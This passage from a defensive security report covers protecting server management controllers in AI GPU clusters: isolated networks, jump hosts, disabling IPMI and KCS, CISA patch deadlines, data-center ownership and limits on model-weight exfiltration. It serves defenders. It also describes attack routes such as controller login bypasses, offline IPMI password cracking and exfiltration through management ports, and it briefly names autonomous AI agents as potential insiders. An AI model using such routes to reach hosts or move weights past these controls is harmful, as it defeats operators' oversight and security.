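The management cables can lead to separate switches or to virtual networks on switches that also carry other traffic. Either keeps out an infected office laptop. Separate switches also guard against configuration mistakes on the ordinary network and against an intruder who has taken over its switches. NVIDIA's designs use separate switches inside the rack and shared ones above it. For a cluster with valuable model weights, separate switches above the rack are probably worth the money too, since management traffic is light.

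Administrators usually reach the controllers through a jump host, a guarded machine that they log in to first. It can require a second proof of identity, limit each person to certain controllers and record what they do. An outsider then has to get past the jump host before trying something like the MegaRAC login bypass. CISA's *BOD 23-02*, guidance on a 2023 directive for US federal agencies, advises running the access check on a device separate from the management interface, so that the check still works if the interface has a flaw. A jump host doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over an administrator's computer or a machine with its own connection to the management network, such as a head node.

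Controllers rarely need to communicate with one another, so the operator can block traffic between them to stop an intruder on one controller from attacking its neighbours directly. Moore recommends giving each device its own VLAN where the network's layout allows. VLAN IDs are 12 bits long, which gives 4,094 usable IDs. An eight-rack GB200 unit has up to 568 controllers directly on the network, so the IDs would run out after seven units unless different groups of switches reused them. Many switches can instead allow each port to exchange traffic only with the uplink, which needs no extra IDs. Routers further up need the same rule, or they will forward traffic between controllers in different racks. These measures don't protect the controllers from the head nodes, which have to reach all of them.

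The rules should also cover connections that the controllers open themselves. A controller may need a time server, a log server and a file server for disk images, but little else. The June 2023 guidance from NSA and CISA advises operators to limit or block controllers' internet access. If a controller must fetch updates from the internet, the operator should allow only that traffic, and only during the download, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. Such a rule makes it harder to send stolen weights out through the management port, because the intruder must first find another machine to forward them.

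### How it fails

A controller can end up on the wrong network without anyone noticing. Kerner reports that if a controller on a shared port has its settings reset or corrupted, it may request an address automatically and join whatever network the cable leads to. Moore told his DEF CON audience that controllers are usually exposed because someone turned on automatic addressing for the wrong port. An operator can check for this by scanning the servers' ordinary network for anything that responds like a controller, which should find nothing if the cluster is properly separated.

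Machines connected to both networks are harder to avoid. In NVIDIA's design, they include the two head nodes and possibly the three Kubernetes servers. Every compute tray arguably counts too, because an intruder can enter its controller through KCS and leave through the management port. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that the 2026 flaws may let intruders bypass network segmentation. Operators can limit this risk by closing the host's channels to the controller and blocking traffic between controllers.

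Remote vendor support can give attackers another way in. A manufacturer's engineers may need a controller's logs or console to diagnose a fault. A permanent connection is the most convenient way to provide them, but it adds the manufacturer's staff and computers to the cluster's trusted computing base. In January 2023, CISA, NSA and a body that serves US state and local governments warned that attackers were misusing legitimate remote management software. Sending the manufacturer a copy of the logs is safer. If that isn't enough, its engineer can use the operator's jump host, with an account that expires when the repair is finished.

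Isolation can also make operators careless. Nearly all of Moore's 694 HPE controllers with factory passwords were on internal networks. HPE's last iLO 4 firmware version was running on 269 of the 694, so somebody had kept those machines up to date without changing the password. At least 490 of the 694 were in blade servers, which administrators set up through the chassis rather than one controller at a time. Cluster software that configures GPU trays in bulk could easily skip the password change too. InfoQ adds that sometimes neither the infrastructure team nor the security team takes responsibility for controllers, and recommends clearly assigning it.

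### Two lists of advice

Moore ended his 2026 talk with six measures, listed in order of priority. They overlap surprisingly little with the advice NSA and CISA gave three years earlier.

| Measure | Moore (2026) | NSA and CISA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off IPMI | First | Not listed separately |
| Close KCS and block its drivers | Second | Not listed separately |
| Usernames and passwords | Third: both unique to each device | Strong passwords, and a separate account for each administrator |
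| Use only Redfish | Fourth | Not listed separately |
| Separate networks | Fifth: one VLAN per device | A VLAN for controllers, with few machines allowed to reach them |
| Dedicated port | Sixth | Notes that many products have one |
| Check for updates | Not listed | Monthly or quarterly |
| Check firmware for changes | Not listed | Regularly, with scanning tools and integrity alerts |
| Keep sensitive work on hardened machines | Not listed | Yes |
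| Secure unused controllers | Not listed | Yes |

The agencies leave detailed settings to each vendor's hardening guide, which may well recommend turning off IPMI. Moore's list mostly covers keeping intruders out, while much of the agencies' list covers maintenance and detection. He may have left out patching because most of the flaws he described had no patch when he gave the talk. An operator needs both lists, and Moore's first two items are the best place to start because they prevent whole groups of attacks with little effort.

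Turning off IPMI takes some preparation because old monitoring scripts may depend on it. NVIDIA's cluster manager already uses Redfish for power control by default. If a controller can't turn IPMI off, the operator can at least disable cipher zero and logins with an empty username, though neither step stops the controller from giving out password hashes. In Moore's internal sample, 1,576 devices opened a session with cipher zero and 3,239 accepted an empty username.

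A program that connects to a controller over Redfish should check the controller's certificate, because otherwise a machine in between can pose as the controller and collect the password. Moore counted 65,929 devices with weak, expired or self-signed certificates, and 24,604 that still had the vendor's default one. Moore's internet research also found 11,761 controllers that accepted the factory-set password for SNMP, the monitoring protocol. Of these, 11,269 returned a table of neighbouring devices, which an intruder could use to map the network.

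Closing KCS disables some inventory and firmware update tools that run on the host and use it. An operator who needs those tools can restrict KCS partially with settings that OpenBMC and Lenovo offer, but if customers have full rights on the host, only closing it completely during the lease is safe.

### A username nobody can guess

Moore advises making the username unique as well as the password, because an intruder attacking an IPMI login can test passwords offline but has to test usernames by querying the controller. If the username were ten random capital letters and the controller answered 1,000 requests per second, trying every combination would take about 4,500 years. The defence fails if the factory account is still active or if the intruder can watch an IPMI login, which sends the username unencrypted. A unique username still takes little effort to set up and adds a second layer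 of protection for controllers that have to keep IPMI on.

The agencies advise giving each administrator their own account to show who did what, which seems to conflict with using a random account on each device. A jump host can reconcile the two. Administrators log in to it under their own names, and it connects to the controller with the device's random account. The jump host's log has to record who connected, since the controller's log shows the same account every time.

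### Logs and inventory

Controllers should send their logs to another machine immediately, because an intruder who takes over a controller can erase or alter the logs stored on it. Even intact logs miss some attacks, such as requests for password hashes and access through ASPEED's memory bridges. Network records can reveal some of what the logs miss. If only the head nodes and the jump host should connect to controllers, a connection from any other machine is cause for alarm.

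An operator also needs a complete list of controllers. The cluster manager's records aren't enough, since NVIDIA's instructions let installers leave out the BlueField cards' controllers. OOBscan, an open-source scanner from Moore's team, recognises 95 products. An operator can compare its results with the cluster manager's records and with what the company bought, and should account for any device that appears in only one of the three. The list should include each controller's firmware version, taken from a signed report where the hardware can produce one.

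The agencies point out that a server can have a TPM without anything measuring the controller's firmware. They recommend keeping sensitive work on hardware that can check both the controller's firmware and the host's. This gives a company with mixed generations of servers a reason to keep model weights off the older ones.

### What CISA's directives require

In June 2023, CISA issued BOD 23-02, a binding operational directive (a compulsory order to US civilian agencies) covering management interfaces that are reachable from the internet. Agencies have 14 days after discovering such an interface to take it off the public internet or put access control in front of it (CISA, 2023). The guidance lists HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC as examples of interfaces that should never be directly reachable from the internet.

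Compliance did not follow at once. Researchers soon found out-of-band devices, including Lantronix console servers, exposed on federal agencies' networks, according to Security Affairs.

The directive requires little isolation. Jump hosts and small separate networks satisfy it, but so does letting everyone on an organisation's internal network reach the controllers. An infected laptop could then attack all of them, and Moore found that about 29 percent of the devices in his internal sample were open without a password. The directive also doesn't require agencies to report an inventory of their management interfaces, although CISA expects them to keep one.

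On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, which sets deadlines for fixing flaws. According to Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, agencies have 180 days to start meeting those deadlines, which gives them until 7 December 2026. The announcement presents the directive as an improvement on two older directives about patching. BOD 23-02, which covers exposed interfaces, isn't one of the two, so it apparently still applies.

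The deadlines depend on four questions: whether the device is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether it gives them total or partial control. DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, reproduce all 16 combinations. The eight for flaws that give total control, as a login bypass on a controller usually would, are these:

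| Flaw | Publicly exposed | Not publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, can be automated | 3 days, with a check for intrusion | 3 days, with a check for intrusion |
| Known attacks, can't be automated | 3 days, with a check for intrusion | 14 days |
| No known attacks, can be automated | 3 days | 60 days |
| No known attacks, can't be automated | 14 days | At the next major upgrade |

The MegaRAC flaw would almost certainly be in the top row, since an intruder needs only a simple web request to exploit it. An agency would have to fix it within three days, even on an isolated network, whereas CISA allowed three weeks in 2025. Checking for updates quarterly, which is still acceptable under the 2023 guidance, is far too infrequent to meet a three-day deadline.

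Isolation matters most for flaws that attackers aren't yet known to have used. Moore's login bypasses would probably be in the third row, so taking a controller off the internet extends the deadline from three days to 60. The longer deadline is reasonable for an ordinary server, but in a GPU cluster, an intruder who reaches the management network may find hundreds of controllers with the same flaw. An AI company would do better to treat that network as exposed and use the shorter deadline.

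The required check for intrusion will be difficult on controllers. CISA recommends that an agency preserve data from the device's memory within 24 hours and apply the patch only after collecting the evidence, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Operators have few tools for copying a controller's memory, and the restart that follows an update erases that memory. They will often have to rely on saved firmware images, logs stored elsewhere and network records.

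Few organisations patch this quickly. According to Tenable, citing Verizon's annual report on data breaches, organisations fully fixed 26 percent of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Those figures cover all kinds of software. The share for controllers is unlikely to be higher, because their fixes have to pass through a server maker first.

Neither directive applies to an AI company's own systems, but both cover systems that others run on behalf of federal agencies. FedRAMP (2023), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, notes that such directives require certain cloud providers to act. BOD 26-04 binds contractors only through their contracts, which agencies must now review.

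### Cloudflare's fleet

Cloudflare runs servers in more than 270 cities, and its engineers Chamorro and Weekly have described how it protects the controllers on those servers. The company keeps each management network inside its own data center and behind jump hosts. It also limits which applications on a host can contact the controller. Some applications still have access because Cloudflare uses them to install some updates and collect some logs. This approach suits a company whose customers don't get full rights on its servers.

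Cloudflare also disables the factory accounts on its controllers. This protects them better than a new password would, because an intruder can no longer use the well-known username. It regularly changes the passwords of its remaining fixed accounts. Its controllers log every restart and firmware change, successful and failed logins, what each user or service was allowed to do, and whether someone used the serial console, the command line or the web page.

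Some of Cloudflare's servers still ran firmware with the Pantsdown flaw, which a trusted vendor brought to the company's attention. With these measures in place, however, an intruder would probably have needed control of a host first to exploit the flaw. Chamorro and Weekly don't mention turning off IPMI or blocking traffic between controllers, so their account isn't a complete model for a GPU cluster. It is also the company's own description, from 2022.

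At the time, Cloudflare was moving to OpenBMC, which would let it issue its own certificates to controllers and install fixes faster. It also planned to have newer controller chips and security processors check the controller's firmware signature at startup. The move still looks sound despite the OpenBMC login flaws that runZero published in September 2026, because Cloudflare can fix the affected code itself or leave it out.

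### When production is down

Administrators need the management network most when other systems have failed, so an access rule that adds a minute on a normal day can add hours in an emergency. The best-known example is Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, when a faulty command during maintenance cut the company's data centers off from the internet. The outage started at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and lasted until the evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

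Facebook (2021) reported that during an outage, its engineers couldn't reach the data centers in the usual way, many of their internal tools had stopped working, and the out-of-band network was also down. The company sent people to the sites, but the buildings were hard to enter, and the company had designed the equipment to be hard to modify even with physical access. Engineers needed extra time to activate the procedures that let them in and allowed them to work on the machines.

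The outage is weaker evidence against isolation than it may seem. Facebook didn't explain why the out-of-band network failed too, but such a network should not fail together with the main network it is meant to help restore. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, lists the lack of out-of-band access among the four causes of the outage. More separation would probably have helped. The locked buildings and hardened equipment did slow the recovery, but Facebook hasn't published how much of the delay they caused.

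The same problem arises wherever access to the management network depends on production systems. A jump host may check passwords against the company's central directory, or need the ordinary name servers to find a controller. Separate switches are of little use if the only login server is behind a failed link. Cloudflare's administrators log in through Cloudflare One, a service the company runs itself, and Chamorro and Weekly don't describe a fallback in case it fails.

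An operator can avoid this by giving the management network its own name server and internet connection, and by keeping a few emergency accounts that work without the central directory. Two people could each hold half of each password, and any use of these accounts should set off an alarm. Staff also need to practise, ideally by disconnecting the production network and restarting a rack without it.

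An intruder can also get in through the emergency route. Operators often build it from serial console servers, such as the Opengear model that a researcher took over without a login in November 2026, so it needs the same patching and monitoring as the controllers. For a company that mainly wants to protect model weights, stricter access is still worth some delay, because an extra three hours of downtime loses three hours of work, while nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model.

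## What changes when an AI company owns the data center

An AI company that rents GPUs usually leaves the controllers, their passwords and the management network to its provider. Owning the building doesn't by itself change the attack surface, because the new servers come with the same kind of controller as the rented ones. The attack surface changes more if the company also runs its own servers, and most if it designs the servers and writes their firmware, which is rare outside the largest cloud companies.

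### Building, servers and firmware

An AI company that owns its data center decides who can get to the racks. Someone with physical access could attach a programming device to a controller's flash chip, or steal a tray that still holds working passwords. But ownership makes no difference to an intruder who attacks a controller over the network, because they never need to enter the building.

The company that administers the servers sets the controllers' passwords, writes the network rules and installs the patches, and it may not be the company that bought the servers. If an AI company pays a contractor to run its servers, the contractor's staff have the controller passwords and are as much a part of the trusted computing base as a cloud provider's staff would be.

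Other decisions are final before the server arrives. The design determines which controller chip the board has, whether a separate chip checks the controller's firmware, whose key must sign updates, and whether the controller can share the host's network port. Moore notes that the board's designer made that last choice "years before anyone drew the network".

xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis shows how these kinds of ownership come apart. The company runs the site itself, but bought its first GPU servers there from Dell and Supermicro. It could choose the passwords and the network layout, while the controller firmware presumably came from the makers, as it does for their other customers.

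### Four arrangements compared

The table shows who usually does what when an AI company uses a large public cloud, a specialised GPU cloud, its own servers in a rented hall, or its own site. Contracts differ and are seldom public, so a particular provider may divide the work differently.

| | Large public cloud | Specialised GPU cloud | Own servers, rented hall | Own site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
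| Who writes the controller firmware | The cloud company for its own designs, otherwise the server maker | The server maker | The server maker | The server maker |
| Who holds the signing keys | The cloud company for its own designs, otherwise the server maker | The server maker | The server maker | The server maker |
| Who has the administrator passwords | The cloud company | The GPU cloud | The AI company and any contractor | The AI company and any contractor |
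| Who shares the management network | The cloud's other servers, unless it separates them | Other customers' servers, unless the provider separates them | Nobody, unless the hall's owner supplies the network | Nobody |
| Who decides when to patch | The cloud company | The GPU cloud, once the maker has a fix | The AI company, once the maker has a fix | The AI company, once the maker has a fix |

The last two columns are almost identical because moving the same servers from a rented hall to a company's own site changes who handles physical security, but not who writes or signs the firmware. The bigger change comes earlier, when a company stops renting servers and starts running its own.

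"Server maker" in the table includes NVIDIA. A large cloud provider that writes the firmware for its main controllers may still depend on NVIDIA for the controller on the GPU assembly. It can avoid this by using its own accelerators, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, but then its customers have to run their models on those chips.

### Why the attack surface stays

An AI company that moves from a cloud to its own site will recognise most of the equipment there. AMI's *Solutions for Data Centers* advertises a single rack-management product to ordinary businesses, the largest cloud companies and specialised GPU clouds. OpenBMC is just as widespread. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* counts contributions from 72 companies by early 2025 and more than 900 forks (separate copies that others can modify). A flaw in this shared code can affect servers in all four arrangements.

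A company that owns its data center also still needs to control its servers remotely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes hardware failures in large AI data centers as daily and sometimes hourly events. One failed server can interrupt a training run that takes weeks. Companies also tend to build where power is available, which in the United States can mean North Dakota or Wyoming, far from most of their engineers. An owner with a remote site probably depends on its management controllers more than a company with servers in a city.

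Guo and Tomlinson describe how an attacker can get enough access to a server to alter its UEFI firmware, either by renting the whole machine or by taking over its controller. If the data center's owner has no outside customers, an attacker can't rent a machine but could still take over a controller.

Companies have often left controllers on their own networks accessible without a password, as Moore's internal sample showed. A private network does help, because an intruder has to get inside the company before using those weaknesses. But owning the devices evidently didn't lead the companies to fix them.

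A new owner also receives controllers with passwords set at the factory. Moore found two makers that ship each server with a different password, which the factory's software chooses and writes to the controller, so the maker could have kept a copy. Changing the password at installation solves this if the installers do it on every device.

Even a company that designs its own servers can depend on a manufacturer's firmware. The engineers Chamorro and Weekly explain that several contract manufacturers build servers to Cloudflare's specifications, but Cloudflare still needed Quanta's patch to close the Pantsdown flaw. They describe proprietary controller firmware as less transparent and more cumbersome to maintain.

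As an owner adds and replaces equipment, it has more controllers to configure. In Eclypsium's podcast *Securing the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2025), the company's Wes Dobry reports that AI providers expect a GPU system to stop being the most efficient choice after about a year. Most owners will surely keep such expensive equipment for longer. But an owner with ten eight-rack GB200 units has 7,120 controllers. Even if it replaces them only every four years, it has to bring 1,780 new ones into service each year, or about five a day, and change the factory settings on each.

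An owner with several sites also has to connect them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that training one model across several data centers can expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers may intercept the traffic. Administrators will usually want to reach the controllers at every site from one place. If they use the same links for this, an intruder at the least protected site may get a route to the others.

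### What an owner can remove

The clearest change is that the data center no longer has other customers. On a bare-metal cloud, an attacker can get full rights on a host by renting it. At a site with no outside customers, the attacker first has to break into a host, trick an employee or get hired. This removes the easiest way in, along with the risk that a previous customer left malicious code in the firmware.

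The benefit disappears if the company sells its spare capacity. It also shrinks if the company gives its own users full rights on the hosts, since someone who steals an employee's account then gets much the same access as a renting customer. Guo and Tomlinson include autonomous AI agents among the possible insiders, and their warning about shared equipment covers companies' own data centers as well as clouds. A company that lets agents run experiments should therefore keep them in environments without access to the host's KCS driver, as a careful cloud provider would do with an unknown customer.

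An owner can also dismiss outside administrators, choose who holds the controller passwords, and require two of those people for dangerous actions, such as replacing firmware on a whole rack. A cloud customer normally has no say in who holds the passwords and may not know how many people do. But a new site may have a small team. If one person administers the controllers, the network and the logs, a dishonest or careless employee could do more damage there than at a large cloud with separate departments.

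A company that runs only its own work can turn off features more easily than a cloud provider can. A provider can also close KCS and disable IPMI, but it has to support many customers and their tools. An owner could also block virtual disks and the remote console except during repairs. More importantly, it can scan its own management network to check that the settings took effect. A cloud customer usually has to rely on the provider's word or an auditor's report.

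Some of the owner's powers depend on what it asks for before buying, such as the controller's source code. But source code alone doesn't show that the maker built the installed firmware from it. To check that, the owner also needs a reproducible build, a process that always produces the same firmware image from the same code. The owner's engineers can then build the image themselves and compare its hash with that of the maker's image.

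Dobry asks for something simpler, a reliable hash of the controller's firmware. He complained in June 2025 that none of the common controllers, including Supermicro's, HPE's and Dell's, let an operator verify what they were running. Eclypsium sells firmware checks, so it has an interest in describing the gap as wide, and Supermicro's feature list does include remote attestation. A buyer can settle the question by asking for a demonstration on the exact model that covers the controller as well as the host.

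The same podcast describes customers who X-ray new equipment and compare the images with known chip layouts. This can reveal an added or substituted part, though not a malicious program in a genuine chip. Few cloud customers could inspect their provider's servers this way.

A company that orders tens of thousands of servers can write its demands into the contract, while one that orders a few dozen will probably have to accept the standard firmware.

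The largest buyers could also ask for their own firmware signing key. They could then install a fix without waiting for the maker, and make their controllers reject every older image. But they would have to protect that key for as long as the servers are in use. A thief could use it to sign malicious firmware for the whole fleet, and a company that lost the key might be unable to update its controllers. A company without experience protecting such keys would do better to start by requiring both its own signature and the maker's, if the maker supports that.

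### Companies that design their own security chips

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have designed some of this equipment or firmware themselves. In 2017 Google described Titan, a security chip that sits between the flash chip and the first component to start, which may be the baseboard management controller. Titan can check the startup firmware before the machine runs it. Microsoft's Project Cerberus does a similar job by controlling access to the flash chips, and Microsoft shared the design through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs.

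Amazon's Nitro System moves networking, storage and management work from the main processors to cards that Amazon designed. A separate Nitro security chip on the motherboard controls changes to the firmware. It also sits between the baseboard management controller and the main processor, so Amazon can block their connection on servers in use. Blocking it helps keep the controller from reading or altering the host's memory, a problem that checking the controller's firmware at startup does not address.

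Meta, then called Facebook, wrote open-source controller firmware for its own equipment in the mid-2010s. In 2018 it joined Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft in founding the shared OpenBMC project.

These are the companies' own descriptions of their designs, so they are better evidence of what the companies intended than of how well the designs work. The designs also don't fix flaws in genuine firmware, such as OpenBMC's login bypasses. The companies may have replaced or removed the flawed IPMI code in their versions, but outsiders can't easily tell.

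### Whether a large cloud is safer than an owner's standard servers

A single server that a large cloud provider designed for its own use probably has a smaller attack surface than a standard server in an AI company's own data center. The cloud provider can leave out functions it doesn't use, put its own chip between the controller and the host, and install fixes as soon as its engineers have tested them. The AI company gets firmware with functions for every kind of customer and has to wait for the manufacturer's fixes. It may also have nobody on staff who has examined controller firmware before.

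The cloud as a whole compares less favourably because it has far more servers, customers and administrators, and its management software may be able to reach many of those servers. NVIDIA warns that a compromised controller can give an intruder lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet. A cloud provider can limit this risk by dividing its management network into small parts, but customers generally can't check how well it has done so.

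Whether an AI company is better off owning its data center therefore depends on which attackers worry it most. Against a remote intruder with a newly published exploit, a cloud provider's own designs and quick patches help more than owning the data center does. A company that worries mainly about the provider's employees or other customers has a stronger reason to run its own servers. Confidential computing can narrow the difference for workloads that support it.

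The case for renting from a specialised GPU cloud is weaker. The provider usually buys the same standard servers that an AI company would buy, and it also serves other customers. An experienced provider may still run the servers better. CoreWeave's testers, for example, found a flaw in Supermicro's firmware that a new owner's staff might well have missed. But an AI company that can maintain servers as well as the provider does gives up little by leaving, and it no longer has to share with other customers.

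Staff matter more than the building in all of these comparisons. A company that can afford a data center can afford a small team of firmware engineers, and should hire them before it orders the servers. If it waits until the racks arrive, the engineers can still change passwords and network rules but can no longer choose the server boards.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The five security levels correspond to those classes:

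| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The levels describe what a system can withstand, so a company doesn't reach a higher one just by owning its data center. RAND's study covers the theft of weights and assumes that leading models take up terabytes of storage. That size makes theft easier to notice or prevent, but only if the company monitors every route data could take out, including the controllers' management ports.

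A later study from RAND extends the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so much of it is outside the GPU cluster. If an AI company moves only its GPUs to its own site, the controllers on its code and document servers stay where they were.

### The draft standard for level 5

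In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force set out what a company would need to build to reach level 5, the highest security level. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force is a non-profit group that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the GPU cloud Fluidstack contributed to the draft, but don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

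Version 0.1 doesn't mention baseboard management controllers or out-of-band networks, partly because it covers only measures that take years to prepare. It leaves many others to existing government standards, including startup checks for components other than AI accelerators. But a controller is soldered to the motherboard, and a buyer can't add a missing root of trust to its chip later, so the choice of controller seems to belong on a list of decisions to make early.

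Several of the draft's rules would still affect controllers. The whole level 5 network must be cut off from outside networks, so a manufacturer could not log in to repair a server and a controller could not download updates from the internet. Machines with direct access to model weights go into even more isolated "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run. A company following that rule would also have to restrict the controllers' virtual disks, because an administrator could otherwise use one to boot unapproved software on a host.

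The draft's most useful rule against weight theft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set the figure. To make the theft of a one-terabyte model take at least a year, a company could let out only about 32 kilobytes (a quarter of a megabit) per second. A controller's one-gigabit port is almost 4,000 times faster, so one forgotten management cable would defeat the limit.

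Even normal monitoring could exceed the limit on outgoing data. If each of the 144 main controllers in an eight-rack unit sends out one kilobyte of readings and logs per second, they send 144 kilobytes per second in total, four and a half times the limit. The company would have to keep the monitoring software inside the enclave and send out only summaries. It would also have to count management traffic and model output against the same limit, since a thief could otherwise use both.

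Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. Such a limit protects against theft through a baseboard management controller only if it covers the management network. A company's security commitments are easier to judge if it states whether the limit covers that network, who holds the controller passwords, and who can sign the firmware.

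Another proposal in the draft would limit what an intruder could gain through the controller. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators to keep the host out of their memory and to decrypt data only inside the accelerator. An intruder who used a controller to take over the host would then find only encrypted weights. Current products don't fully achieve this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, the isolation still depends on protected features of the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to approach chip makers while a product is still being designed, because a buyer can't influence the design afterwards.

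Such accelerators would not prevent sabotage, since a controller could still switch the server off. The draft includes availability among its goals, which would justify covering controllers in a later version even if the accelerators fully protected the weights. The current draft already lets companies name critical components that they will develop or rebuild themselves, and a company with enough engineers could include its controller firmware.

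### What NIST has drafted so far

Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers. They list leaked passwords, insecure remote interfaces, memory errors and attacks on the host as risks from baseboard management controllers. They recommend hardware roots of trust, confidential computing and zero trust, in which every user and device has to prove its identity for each request, but they don't give a separate set of defences for the controllers.

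They also acknowledge that AI data centers have no established security standards of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reports that, as a result, AI companies and data center operators either follow the rules for ordinary data centers or improvise. Public comments on the NIST draft closed on 25 September 2026. Until NIST or another body writes specific rules, an AI company that builds its own site has to put the requirements for its controllers into its purchase contracts.
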